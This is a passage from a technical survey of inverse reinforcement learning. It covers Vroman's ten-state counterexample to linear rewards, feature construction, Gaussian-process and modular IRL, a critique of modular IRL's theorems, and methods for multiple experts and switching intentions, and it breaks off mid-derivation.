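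A more direct approach is to choose a large $K$ and merge duplicates afterwards. *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) does this for radars that switch between tasks, merging rewards that lead to similar behaviour. Other methods, including Choi and Kim's, infer the number of clusters along with the rewards.

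## Rewards nonlinear in the features, 2007 to 2014

Sorting experts into clusters doesn't help if a linear reward cannot explain even a single expert's behaviour. Assuming a linear reward when the true one is nonlinear is often harmless, because the best linear approximation can still lead to the right behaviour. But Vroman designed a ten-state problem in which this assumption always leads to the wrong behaviour.

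### Ten states that defeat every linear reward

The agent can choose among four directions in state $S_0$ and has no choice in any other state. Two features mark whether a state is red and whether it is striped, and a state with neither property is white. Going right leads to a loop that alternates between a red state and a striped one, starting with the red state. Going up leads to a similar loop that starts with the striped state. Going left leads only to white states. Going down leads through two white states to one that is both red and striped, and the agent returns to that state every third step. The expert's reward is 1 in a state that is both red and striped and 0 everywhere else, so the expert goes down.

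Let a linear reward give weight $x$ to red and $y$ to striped. Leaving aside a 10 per cent chance that any move sends the agent back to $S_0$, the four directions are worth

$$\text{right: } \frac{\gamma x+\gamma^2 y}{1-\gamma^2},\qquad \text{up: } \frac{\gamma y+\gamma^2 x}{1-\gamma^2},\qquad \text{left: } 0,\qquad \text{down: } \frac{\gamma^3(x+y)}{1-\gamma^3}.$$

For a learner to go down, the last value must exceed each of the other three. With $\gamma = 0.9$, adding the conditions for right and up gives $5.38(x+y) > 9(x+y)$, which requires $x+y$ to be negative. The condition for left requires $x+y$ to be positive, so no weights satisfy all three conditions. Vroman's thesis prints the condition for up as $y < 0.09x$, but its formulas give $y < -0.77x$. The conclusion is the same with either condition.

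The contradiction holds for every discount factor between 0 and 1. The random returns to $S_0$ don't remove it, because they affect all four directions equally and otherwise act like heavier discounting. Adding a constant to the reward or collecting more demonstrations can't help. A third feature marking the combination would solve the problem, as it would for the driver who slows down near police. Several methods published between 2007 and 2013 were designed to construct such features automatically.

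### Features built from other features

Maximum margin planning, one of the margin methods described earlier, uses linear costs, which are negative rewards. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (2007), extended it to add new features as it runs. Each round has four steps:

1. Fit weights to the current features, which gives every cell of the map a cost.
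2. Make all cells off the demonstrated path slightly cheaper, so that the demonstration has to win by a margin, and find the cheapest path.
3. Label the feature vectors along this planned path $+1$ and those along the demonstrated path $-1$.
4. Train a classifier on these labels, apply it to every cell of every map, and add its output as a new feature.

A positive weight on the new feature raises the cost of the wrong path and lowers the cost of the right one. The classifier can be a decision tree, which makes the cost a nonlinear function of the original features.

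In one test, a person drew routes on an aerial photograph. The features were the brightness of each pixel, five blurred copies of the image and a constant. With these features, the linear method assigned nearly the same cost everywhere and planned straight lines. The boosted method performed much better on a separate area, and its first new feature was largely a road detector. It even outperformed the linear method when the latter had extra features that people had designed for these images.

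Ratliff and colleagues also trained an outdoor robot on 301 examples of human driving. After a few rounds of boosting, the learned costs had a lower average error than costs that engineers had tuned over weeks of field tests. This is weaker evidence than the photograph test, because boosting started from the engineers' own feature maps and the reported error seems to be measured on the training examples.

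Boosting has trouble when most of the features are irrelevant. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) proposed FIRL, which selects features as well as combining them. As Vroman describes it, FIRL alternates between two steps. The first finds a reward for every state that makes the demonstrations optimal while staying as close as possible to a weighted sum of the current features. The second fits a regression tree to that reward, and the tree's branches test the original features. Each leaf becomes a new feature, equal to 1 in the states that reach it. In the ten-state problem, a tree that tests whether a state is red and then whether it is striped has a leaf for exactly the states that are both.

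Levine and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated highway. The table gives results for a "lawful" driver, who drives fast except in the right-hand lane. Feature distance measures how far the learner's average features are from the expert's.

| Method | Actions predicted wrongly | Feature distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
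| Boosting, given only a speed feature at first | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
| Boosting | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.07 |
| Linear maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Projection | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 |

Ordinary boosting did no better than the linear method, and both slowed to a speed of 1 after a short distance. The version that started with a speed feature matched the expert's average speed to two decimal places but sometimes sped in the right-hand lane, the only thing this expert avoids. Levine and colleagues attributed FIRL's advantage to its use of the whole state space, since the boosting classifier uses only the states on two paths.

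FIRL assumes that the expert makes no mistakes, so it constructs features to explain any mistakes the expert does make. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013), like FIRL, combines yes-or-no features with AND and NOT, but it uses the Boltzmann likelihood from Bayesian IRL. Its prior does not fix the number of combinations in advance. A sampler repeatedly adds, removes and negates features within the combinations and changes the weights, favouring changes that make the demonstrations more probable.

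They tested it on the *objectworld*, a grid of randomly placed coloured objects. The true reward is 1 near both colour 1 and colour 2, $-2$ near colour 1 alone, and 0 elsewhere. Their method found four combinations, compared with 21 for FIRL. The two with the largest weights were exactly the two conditions in the true reward. The third added a penalty that depended on colour 3, even though colour 3 has no effect on the true reward.

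Choi and Kim also applied the method to 500 taxi trips in San Francisco, on a network of 20,531 road segments. It predicted 86.3 per cent of turns, compared with 85.0 per cent for Bayesian IRL with the original features and 77.1 per cent for the shortest path. For whole routes, measured by distance, the figures were 48.7, 46.9 and 32.9 per cent. A linear reward therefore achieved most of the improvement over the shortest path, and nonlinearity added less than two percentage points on these trips. Some of the feature combinations were easy to interpret, such as one that penalized turning on a highway except for a soft right turn, which is how drivers take an exit ramp.

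### Gaussian process rewards

Constructing features explicitly is unnecessary if the reward can be any reasonably smooth function of them. Levine and colleagues took this approach in 2011 with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution. A *kernel* specifies how strongly the values at two points vary together. Their kernel for states with features $\phi$ and $\phi'$ is

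$$k(\phi,\phi') = h\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_j \lambda_j(\phi_j-\phi'_j)^2\Big),$$

where $h$ sets the overall size of the rewards and $\lambda_j \ge 0$ is the relevance of feature $j$. States that differ only in features with zero relevance must have the same reward. If a feature has high relevance, changing it can change the reward completely.

In ordinary Gaussian process regression, the researcher observes noisy values of the function. In IRL the rewards are hidden, so Levine and colleagues treat them as unknowns. They choose a set of *inducing points* in feature space, with rewards $u$, and interpolate the reward everywhere else as $r = K_{r,u}K_{u,u}^{-1}u$, where the matrices $K$ contain kernel values. Their algorithm, *GPIRL*, then adjusts $u$ and the kernel's parameters to maximize

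$$\log P(\text{data}\mid r)\;-\;\tfrac12u^\top K_{u,u}^{-1}u\;-\;\tfrac12\log|K_{u,u}|\;+\;\log P(h,\lambda),$$

leaving out a constant. The first term is the log likelihood of the recorded actions under the soft Q-values of maximum causal entropy IRL. The second penalizes rewards that differ between similar states. The third favours kernels that treat many states as similar, and the last is a prior on the kernel's parameters.

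An example with two inducing points shows how the middle terms determine relevance. Suppose the points differ by 1 in a single feature and $h = 1$. The correlation between their rewards is then 0.9 if the relevance is 0.21, and 0.135 if it is 4. The table gives the sum of the second and third terms.

| Rewards at the two points | Low relevance (0.21) | High relevance (4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.30 | −0.87 |
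| 1 and −1 | −9.17 | −1.15 |

Low relevance gives a better score than high relevance, by 1.2, if the demonstrations suggest equal rewards, but high relevance is better by 8.0 if they suggest opposite rewards. GPIRL can therefore learn which features matter while it learns the reward.

The prior on the parameters is necessary because the objective could otherwise grow without limit. As all the relevances approach zero, the points become perfectly correlated and $-\log|K_{u,u}|$ goes to infinity, provided the rewards shrink to zero too. Levine and colleagues therefore penalized near-perfect correlation. The objective can still have several peaks, and they restarted the optimization from random points when they used a more flexible kernel.

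Inverting $K_{u,u}$ takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inducing points. Levine and colleagues used the states in the demonstrations plus some random ones as inducing points, which keeps this number well below the total number of states in a large problem. The time for the rest of the kernel computation grows only linearly with the number of states.

One test of GPIRL used a 32-by-32 objectworld with demonstrations of eight steps each. With 16 or more demonstrations, the learned reward produced behaviour as good as the true reward did, including on new grids. Adding irrelevant colours did little harm. Linear maximum entropy IRL and FIRL both lost more reward than GPIRL. In the highway test, the driver sped except near police. GPIRL was only modestly better than the other methods on the training road when the features were yes-or-no, but it was far better on new roads.

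Levine and colleagues generated the synthetic demonstrations from the same model of the expert that GPIRL assumes, which puts FIRL at a disadvantage. But the results with human demonstrations were similar, so this model was probably close to how people drove in the simulator. Levine and colleagues also acknowledged that they had chosen tasks that are hard for linear methods, and expected little difference where good features are already available.

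A later comparison supports the general ranking. *Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced a kernel version of the projection method and tested it on grids with deliberately nonlinear rewards. It reports that GPIRL lost the least value, the kernel version was typically about 5 per cent behind, and linear projection came last.

GPIRL has to solve the whole decision problem for every candidate reward, which is impractical for a robot arm with many continuous joint angles. Levine and Koltun's *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) avoids this by approximating the reward only near the demonstrations, so the demonstrations only need to be better than nearby alternatives.

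### Modular IRL

Each of these methods ties the inference of rewards to one particular way of representing them. Vroman separated the two tasks so that any regression program could handle the second. The resulting algorithm, *modular IRL*, starts with a function $h_0$ that gives every state a reward of zero, and each iteration $t$ does the following:

1. Compute the reward of every state from its features, $r_t(s) = h_{t-1}(\phi(s))$.
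2. Run $K$ steps of value iteration with the Boltzmann average, as in MLIRL, to get a policy.
3. Compute the log likelihood $L$ of the recorded actions under this policy.
4. Compute the derivative of $L$ with respect to the reward of each state separately.
5. Move each reward a little in the direction that raises the likelihood, $r'_t(s) = r_t(s) + \alpha\,\partial L/\partial r_t(s)$.
6. Train the regression program to predict $r'_t(s)$ from $\phi(s)$, and call the result $h_t$.

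The fourth step uses the same recursion as MLIRL, but with one derivative per state instead of one per weight. The regression then extends what the algorithm learns to other states with similar features, as the feature weights do in MLIRL. Since the regression only needs pairs of features and target rewards, it can use decision trees, which have no smooth parameters for a gradient to adjust. Later neural-network methods instead pass the gradient to the network's weights.

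The first iteration on the ten-state problem shows why the choice of regression matters. All rewards start at zero, so the policy at $S_0$ chooses each direction with probability 1/4. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the expert goes down once. If value iteration runs to convergence and the calculation includes the random returns to $S_0$, the derivatives are as follows.

| States | Derivatives | Average |
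|---|---|---|
| White: two on the way down, two on the left, and $S_0$ | 1.30, 1.05, −0.59, −0.48, 0 | 0.26 |
| Red only | −0.59, −0.48 | −0.53 |
| Striped only | −0.59, −0.48 | −0.53 |
| Red and striped | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The largest increases go to the two white states on the way down, because the agent reaches them before the goal and discounting reduces the goal's derivative. A linear regression must fit a high value for white, low values for red or striped alone, and a high value for red and striped together. The best fit gives red and striped weights of about $-0.1$ each, so the goal gets the lowest value of any state. A tree with a leaf for each row reproduces the averages and gives the goal the highest value. In Vroman's experiments, the tree eventually gave the goal the highest reward and white states a fairly high one.

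When the regression is ordinary least squares, modular IRL is almost the same algorithm as MLIRL. Let row $s$ of a matrix $\Phi$ contain the features of state $s$, and let $g$ be the vector of derivatives from the fourth step. If the current reward is $\Phi\theta$, the regression returns

$$\theta' = (\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top(\Phi\theta+\alpha g) = \theta + \alpha(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top g.$$

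By the chain rule, $\Phi^\top g$ is the gradient that MLIRL follows. The factor in front of it rescales the step, but the step still raises the likelihood if $\alpha$ is small enough and the gradient isn't zero. This isn't guaranteed for trees and other nonlinear regressions, because the fitted function can differ from the targets in ways that lower the likelihood.

### Tests on linear, AND and XOR rewards

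Vroman first checked that the modular approach does not hurt performance when the reward is linear. The task was an 8-by-8 version of the macrocell grid, with 16 blocks of four cells each. MLIRL and modular IRL with linear regression or a regression tree all learned optimal behaviour, averaged over 100 runs. This is expected for the linear version, because $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is four times the identity matrix in this task, so each modular step is a quarter of an MLIRL step.

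MLIRL took 40 seconds and the linear modular version took 120. Vroman attributed the slowness of the modular methods to calls to Weka, the external library that performed the regressions. Another likely reason is that modular IRL tracks 64 derivatives on this grid, one for each cell, while MLIRL tracks 16. The time spent on these derivatives would grow with the number of states even if the regression were instantaneous.

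On the AND problem, Vroman trained the methods on between 1 and 625 trajectories. MLIRL always chose a wrong direction at $S_0$ and scored below an agent that moved at random. The linear version of modular IRL gave both features a weight of zero, so it moved at random. The tree version learned to act optimally even from few trajectories. GPIRL and modular versions that used a Gaussian process or a neural network also succeeded, so this problem shows an advantage for nonlinear rewards over linear ones, but not for modular IRL over GPIRL.

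In the next problem, an agent and a movable block occupy a 4-by-3 grid divided into three rooms, and the agent can push the block as in the game Sokoban. Six features record which room contains the agent and which contains the block. The expert's reward is 1 when either the agent is in the red room or the block is in the blue room, but not both (logical XOR). Vroman used up to 3,125 demonstrations and averaged over 100 runs. The modular versions with a neural network and a Gaussian process reached optimal performance, whereas GPIRL did no better than chance.

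Vroman did not establish why GPIRL failed. Gaussian processes can represent XOR, since one of the successful modular versions used one, so that limitation cannot be the cause. GPIRL's own kernel can also fit any rewards at the four combinations of two yes-or-no features, as long as both features have some relevance.

Optimization is a more plausible cause. Suppose there are two such features, and the rewards of states that differ in one of them have a correlation of 0.9. GPIRL's penalty on the rewards is then 19 times as large for an XOR pattern as for a pattern of the same size that depends on one feature. With a correlation of 0.135, it is only 1.3 times as large. So if GPIRL starts with low relevances, it may have to raise both before the penalty on XOR is small enough, and neither feature helps much without the other. Levine and colleagues had warned that the objective has several peaks.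 More restarts or different starting values might have let GPIRL learn XOR, so one failure on one small problem isn't evidence of a general weakness.

Vroman reported no trouble with local peaks in the modular methods, and thought this was probably because the problems were small. A different difficulty came from regression programs, which often ignore small differences in the targets that could be due to chance. With few states, such a program can return the same reward function after every gradient step, and then the algorithm makes no progress. None of the nonlinear tests used human demonstrations, the objectworld or the highway. They show that modular IRL can learn nonlinear rewards, but give little indication of how it compares with GPIRL on harder tasks.

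### Overfitting and new grids

More flexible rewards can fit accidental patterns in the demonstrations. Vroman initially saw no sign of this, and realized that the usual IRL test hides it, because researchers often score the learned reward in the same environment that produced the demonstrations.

Vroman therefore trained and tested on different environments. Each was a 3-by-3 grid with three yes-or-no features. One feature marked the goal, and the other two were distractors, each present in about half the cells. The expert's reward depended only on the goal feature. Each training grid had one demonstration, and the test used ten new grids. The regression module was a polynomial of degree 0, 1, 2 or 3.

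With the constant reward, the agent never learned to reach the goal. With the linear reward, it performed optimally after five training grids. Vroman writes that the quadratic and cubic rewards needed at least 25 grids, but the description of the experiment lists runs with only 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20. One of these statements must be wrong or incomplete, so the exact number is unreliable, though it is plausible that the quadratic and cubic rewards needed more grids than the linear one.

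The cubic reward should need more grids because it can assign a separate reward to each of the eight combinations of three features that equal 0 or 1. The goal appears in four of these combinations, depending on which distractors are present, and each training grid shows only one of the four. If each distractor is present at the goal half the time, independently of the other, the probability of seeing all four is 23 per cent with five grids, 78 per cent with ten and 99 per cent with twenty. The linear reward can be learned without all four, because it assumes that the goal adds the same amount in every case. Squaring a feature equal to 0 or 1 doesn't change it, so the quadratic reward lacks only one of the cubic's terms, the product of all three features, which explains why it behaved much like the cubic one.

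This experiment favours the linear class by design, since the true reward is linear. The linear class is too simple to succeed on the AND problem. A researcher who doesn't know the form of the reward could choose between classes by holding back some environments and checking how well each class predicts the expert's actions there. Demonstrations from a single environment may not be enough to tell the classes apart.

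### Two theorems

Vroman offers two theoretical results for modular IRL. The first states that the expected gradient is zero at the expert's own policy. Let $x^*(s,a)$ be the expert's occupancy measure and $x^*(s)$ its sum over actions, so that $x^*(s,a) = x^*(s)\,\pi^*(s,a)$. For the reward $r_j$ of any state $j$, the expected derivative of the log likelihood is proportional to

$$\sum_{s,a}\frac{x^*(s,a)}{\pi^*(s,a)}\,\frac{\partial \pi^*(s,a)}{\partial r_j} = \sum_s x^*(s)\,\frac{\partial}{\partial r_j}\sum_a\pi^*(s,a) = 0,$$

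because the probabilities in each state always add up to 1.

The proof is correct, but it shows only that the gradient is zero on average at the true reward. It does not show that the algorithm will reach the true reward from a starting reward of zero, or that no other reward has a zero gradient. Any reward that leads to the same Boltzmann policy has one, including the true reward plus a constant. With a finite record, the gradient at the true reward may not be exactly zero. If a driver whose true probability of changing lane is 0.7 does so three times out of four, the gradient is $3 - 4\times0.7 = 0.2$.

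The theorem also covers only the gradient step, while modular IRL follows each gradient step with a regression. If the regression program smooths its targets or prunes its tree, it can move the reward away from the correct one even when the gradient is zero. If no reward in the class produces the expert's policy, as with linear rewards on the AND problem, the algorithm can never reach the fixed point.

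The second theorem concerns how many demonstrations suffice for the learned policy to be worth at most $\epsilon$ less than the expert's, and its analysis closely follows that of Abbeel and Ng. The thesis prints the required number as

$$m \ge \frac{9|S||A|}{2(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{\delta}{2|S||A|},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. Since $\delta$ is less than 1, the logarithm is negative, and the condition would hold with no demonstrations at all. The fraction inside the logarithm is upside down. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded samples is likely to stray from its true value, and working through it gives $\log(2|S||A|/\delta)$.

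Even the corrected bound is far from practical. For the AND problem, with ten states, four actions, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it requires about 133,000 demonstrations. Vroman's largest run on that problem used 625, and the tree version needed far fewer.

A deeper problem is that the bound concerns only the data. With enough demonstrations, the observed frequencies of states and actions are close to the expert's true occupancy measure, and two policies with similar occupancy measures earn similar rewards. But the proof never shows that the *learned* policy's occupancy measure is close to the observed one. That step is justified for Abbeel and Ng's projection method because the algorithm continues until the learner's average features match the expert's. Modular IRL has no such stopping rule. It may settle on a local maximum, or its reward class may not contain a suitable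 reward.

The AND problem is a counterexample to the theorem as stated, because the theorem places no restriction on the regression. With linear regression, no number of demonstrations makes the learner prefer the right direction at $S_0$. A valid guarantee would need to assume that the regression class contains a suitable reward and that the optimization finds it. Later theory, including *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead estimates the whole set of rewards compatible with the expert's behaviour.

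## Unknown numbers of experts and goals that change midway, 2011 to 2026

A nonlinear reward can represent one expert's complicated preferences, but it does not determine how many rewards to fit to unlabelled demonstrations. EM with MLIRL requires the researcher to choose this number, $K$. It also assigns one reward to each whole trajectory, so it cannot describe a driver who sets off for work and turns back for a forgotten bag. Later methods either removed the need to choose $K$ or allowed the reward to change within a trajectory.

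### One reward per demonstration, with a shared prior

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, avoided choosing $K$ by giving every demonstration its own reward. Because this leaves little data for each reward, they assumed that all the rewards come from one prior distribution, which the method learns from all the demonstrations together. In this *hierarchical* model, the prior is drawn from a distribution over priors and then generates a reward and an inverse temperature for each demonstration, which together determine a Boltzmann policy.

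For example, suppose the records of many drivers show that their weights on changing lane form a bell curve around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A new driver changes lane four times out of four. Maximizing the likelihood alone would push this driver's weight to infinity, but with the learned prior the most probable weight is 1.23. A driver who stays behind the slow car all four times gets a weight of 0.40, still positive. The prior makes extreme estimates less likely, but it can also obscure a driver's unusual preferences. A prior with a single peak also poorly describes a population with two distinct groups.

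Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's simplest algorithm draws a set of rewards, one for each demonstration, and weights the set by the probability it gives to all the demonstrations. This wastes many samples, because one badly fitting reward gives the whole set a low weight. They also used a sampler that makes small changes to the current rewards, as Bayesian IRL does. A second version of the model replaces the Boltzmann policy with a prior on how far the expert falls short of the best policy, which they considered more natural to specify.

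They tested the approach on random decision problems with one 50-step demonstration per task. With 20 tasks, the hierarchical model lost less reward than a model with a single shared reward, and its advantage grew as they added tasks. The test favoured the hierarchical model because they drew the true rewards from the same kind of hierarchy.

### Joining a cluster or opening a new one

Choi and Kim kept the clusters but inferred their number, using a *Dirichlet process mixture*. Its prior allows any number of clusters and favours large ones. Suppose there are $M$ trajectories, and $n_k$ of the others are in cluster $k$. Before the sampler considers the actions in the remaining trajectory, the probabilities of its assignment are

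$$P(\text{join cluster } k)=\frac{n_k}{M-1+\alpha_0},\qquad P(\text{open a new cluster})=\frac{\alpha_0}{M-1+\alpha_0}.$$

The *concentration* $\alpha_0$ controls how readily new clusters appear. If $\alpha_0=1$ and 11 of 12 trajectories are split into clusters of seven and four, the remaining trajectory has a prior probability of 58 per cent of joining the cluster of seven, 33 per cent of joining the cluster of four and 8 per cent of starting a new one.

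The sampler proposes an assignment from these probabilities. If it proposes a new cluster, it also draws a reward for that cluster from a prior over rewards. It then accepts the move with probability

$$\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{P_{\text{new}}(\xi)}{P_{\text{old}}(\xi)}\Big\},$$

where each $P(\xi)$ is the probability of the recorded actions under the corresponding reward. In the earlier example, a trajectory had probability 0.32 under the hurried reward and 0.10 under the cautious one. The sampler would accept a proposed move from the hurried cluster to the cautious one 31 per cent of the time. Most new clusters start with a reward that fits badly, so the sampler usually rejects them, but it keeps one that explains the trajectory well.

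After going through the trajectories, the sampler updates each cluster's reward weights by proposing

$$\theta'_k=\theta_k+\frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla\log f(\theta_k)+\tau\varepsilon,$$

where $f$ is the likelihood of the cluster's trajectories times the prior, $\tau$ sets the step size and $\varepsilon$ is random noise from a standard normal distribution. The gradient moves the proposal towards better rewards, and the noise lets the sampler explore others. An acceptance test corrects for the uneven chances of moving in each direction. One such step is much cheaper than the full IRL problem that EM solves for each cluster, and the method converged faster than EM in Choi and Kim's grid test.

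The researcher must now choose $\alpha_0$ instead of $K$. With 12 trajectories, the expected number of clusters under the prior is 3.1 if $\alpha_0=1$ and 6.5 if $\alpha_0=5$. With $\alpha_0=1$, it rises to 5.2 for 100 trajectories and 7.5 for 1,000. The data can outweigh the prior, but a small set of trajectories may not contain enough evidence to do so.

For a new trajectory, Choi and Kim average the known rewards together with a new reward fitted to that trajectory alone. As a shortcut, they evaluate the new reward at its best-fitting value instead of averaging over the prior. This favours new rewards over known ones. In the lane-change example with a standard normal prior, four changes out of four have a probability of 0.30 under the best-fitting reward weight but 0.13 on average over the prior, so the shortcut more than doubles the weight given to a new reward.

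### Drivers, Mario players and onions

In Choi and Kim's highway test, the Dirichlet process method with a normal prior lost 0.36 in true reward, compared with 0.52 for separate rewards and 0.89 for EM with six clusters. It found an average of 3.1 clusters for the three driving styles. The improvement over separate rewards is fairly clear, at about 2.3 standard errors. The improvement over six-cluster EM is much less certain, since EM's average has a standard error of 0.57. A few EM runs probably ended in very poor solutions. EM with the correct number of clusters did far worse, so the main benefit may be that the sampler can escape bad groupings.

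In the Mario game, the method found five clusters for four players. Choi and Kim counted one error, a coin collector's trajectory grouped with the expert player's. The method also split the "enemy killer" into two clusters. Both had the highest weight on killing enemies and a negative weight on coins, $-1.00$ in one and $-0.42$ in the other. The second cluster contained a single trajectory, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

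*Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (Arora, Banerjee and Doshi, 2020) combines clustering with maximum entropy IRL. Its objective is higher when the trajectories within each cluster are more varied, subject to matching the cluster's average features. The objective also includes the term $\sum_k\rho_k\log\rho_k$, where $\rho_k$ is the share of trajectories in cluster $k$. This term is 0 for a single cluster, $-0.69$ for two equal clusters and $-1.39$ for four, so maximising the objective favours fewer clusters.

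They tested the method in a simulation of a robot arm that removes blemished onions from a conveyor belt. The expert, another simulated robot, used two techniques that the researchers had seen people use at a farm. It either picked up and inspected each onion, or rolled its gripper over many onions for a faster but less accurate check. The table shows how many of the 12 blemished and 12 good onions ended up in the bin.

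| Method | Inspecting each onion: blemished / good | Rolling: blemished / good |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 4 / 0 | 8 / 4 |
| Maximum entropy with clustering | 3 / 0 | 6 / 4 |
| Choi and Kim's method | 2 / 0 | 5 / 5 |
| EM with MLIRL | 3 / 1 | 5 / 4 |

The new method came closest to the expert, but it beat EM by one onion for each technique. The value loss results are stronger evidence. Over five runs at each data size, the new method had consistently lower value loss than Choi and Kim's method, and EM had much higher value loss than both. The new method found the correct two clusters in most runs but only one cluster in a few.

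In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) note that computational demands have limited Bayesian methods in continuous environments. They use a neural network to group trajectories by their movements before fitting any rewards.

### Subgoals within one demonstration

All these methods assign one reward function to a whole trajectory. In 2012, Michini and How's *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applied the same kind of clustering to single state-action pairs. Each cluster has a *subgoal*, which is the only state with a positive reward, and every other state has a reward of zero. This splits a complicated demonstration into simple ones, such as "go to the shop" and "go home".

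The sampler alternates between two steps. It first draws a new subgoal $g_k$ for each cluster, with probability proportional to

$$P(g_k)\prod_{i\in \text{cluster }k}\pi(s_i,a_i\mid g_k),$$

where $\pi$ is the Boltzmann policy for reaching $g_k$. Michini and How print a sum in place of this product, but their own assumptions imply a product. The sampler then reassigns each action, multiplying its probability under a subgoal by the number of other actions with that subgoal. For a new subgoal, it uses the concentration instead of a count.

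Suppose a driver turns left at a crossroads. Of the driver's other actions, 12 are currently assigned to the subgoal "shop" and seven to "home", and $\alpha_0=1$. The left turn has probability 0.1 if the driver is going to the shop, 0.7 if going home and 0.3 under a newly drawn subgoal. Multiplying each probability by the matching count, or by $\alpha_0$ for the new subgoal, gives 1.2, 4.9 and 0.3, so the sampler assigns the turn to "home" with probability 4.9/6.4, or about 0.77.

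Michini and How consider only states the expert visited as possible subgoals, so they can solve one decision problem per visited state at the start and reuse the results throughout. This restriction rules out goals the expert never reached, such as a shop a driver was heading for when the recording stopped.

In *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration*, Michini (2013) tested the subgoal method on a 20-by-20 grid where the expert visited four subgoals and returned to its starting point. A single reward on states cannot explain this behaviour, because an agent that has reached the most rewarding state has no reason to leave. The subgoal method found all four locations, while the three single-reward methods failed. In another test, where a single linear reward generated the behaviour, the subgoal method did about as well as the others. Michini measured errors on the training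 demonstrations, which favours models with more rewards, so the recovered subgoals are better evidence for the method than the errors are.

The method ignores the order of the actions. In a third test it found three correct subgoals, but after 100 iterations it had not settled which subgoal explained some ambiguous steps. Using the neighbouring steps could have helped. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) builds on the method and points out that the original learns neither how the subgoals relate to each other nor a policy that generalizes the expert's strategy.

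### Rewards that switch between states

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015) models the order of the expert's goals explicitly. The expert follows one of $K$ linear rewards at each step, and $\tau_{jk}(s)$ is the probability of switching from reward $j$ to reward $k$ in state $s$. The learner can estimate these probabilities separately for each visited state, or it can predict them from features such as a taxi's speed, which also gives probabilities for unvisited states.

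EM now needs a responsibility for every step. A forward pass collects the evidence up to step $t$, and a backward pass collects the evidence after it:

$$\begin{aligned}
f_t(k)&=\pi_k(s_t,a_t)\sum_j f_{t-1}(j)\,\tau_{jk}(s_t),\\
b_t(j)&=\sum_k\tau_{jk}(s_{t+1})\,\pi_k(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\,b_{t+1}(k).
\end{aligned}$$

The forward pass starts with the probability of each initial reward times the probability of the first action, and the backward pass starts with 1 at the last step. The responsibility of reward $k$ for step $t$ is proportional to $f_t(k)\,b_t(k)$. The M-step then runs MLIRL for each reward, weighting each action by that reward's responsibility for the step, and updates the switching probabilities. If the expert never switches, all the steps in a trajectory have the same responsibilities, and the method reduces to EM with MLIRL.

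For example, suppose a driver is equally likely to start hurried or cautious and keeps the same reward from one step to the next with probability 0.9. The first two actions each have probability 0.8 under the hurried reward and 0.2 under the cautious one. For the third action, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. After three actions, the probability that the driver was cautious at the third step is only 44 per cent, because a single unusual action may be a mistake. If the fourth action has the same probabilities as the third, the probability that the driver was cautious rises to 69 per cent for the third step and is 77 per cent for the fourth.

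Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on two 5-by-5 grids, with up to 1,500 trajectories on one and 500 on the other. On the first, the expert sometimes switched its preference between land and water at two cells. On the second, the expert sometimes turned back at barriers. The method fitted the trajectories better than EM with MLIRL, and its likelihood came close to that of the expert's true model. On the second grid, it also accurately predicted the switching at a barrier that no training trajectory had visited. Nguyen and colleagues show the size of these improvements only in graphs.

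Nguyen and colleagues also used the routes of 59 Singapore taxis between the same two points, on a network of 193 road segments. They chose two rewards because, when they tried three, two were similar. One learned reward favoured driving straight to the destination, and the other favoured a detour along certain roads. Drivers following the detour reward tended to keep following it at low speed and to switch to the direct reward at high speed. EM with MLIRL found two versions of the direct reward and no detour reward. The switching model again had the higher likelihood, but this was calculated on all 59 routes, including those used for fitting. The switching model includes EM with MLIRL as a special case, so its best fit to the same data can never be worse.

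### Thirsty mice and a robot arm

Researchers have since fitted models of this kind to animal behaviour. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, describe three earlier models. Dynamic IRL (2022) lets the reward change smoothly over time. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning (2024) switches between distinct intentions, with probabilities that depend only on the current intention. SWIRL (2025) makes switching depend on the state and lets rewards depend on a short history, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

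Sheng and colleagues' model, PRISM, uses a small recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step. At step $t$ it gives intention $k$ a weight $h_t(k)$, and the responsibility is

$$w_{tk}=\frac{h_t(k)\,\pi_k(s_t,a_t)}{\sum_j h_t(j)\,\pi_j(s_t,a_t)}.$$

This requires no forward and backward passes, because the intentions at different steps are independent once the network has produced its weights. With a recurrent network, later actions therefore do not change the responsibilities of earlier steps, unlike in the driver example.

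The reward step has a closed form because each state and action has its own reward. With $\beta=1$, the Boltzmann policy implies

$$Q_k(s,a)-Q_k(s,b)=\log\pi_k(s,a)-\log\pi_k(s,b).$$

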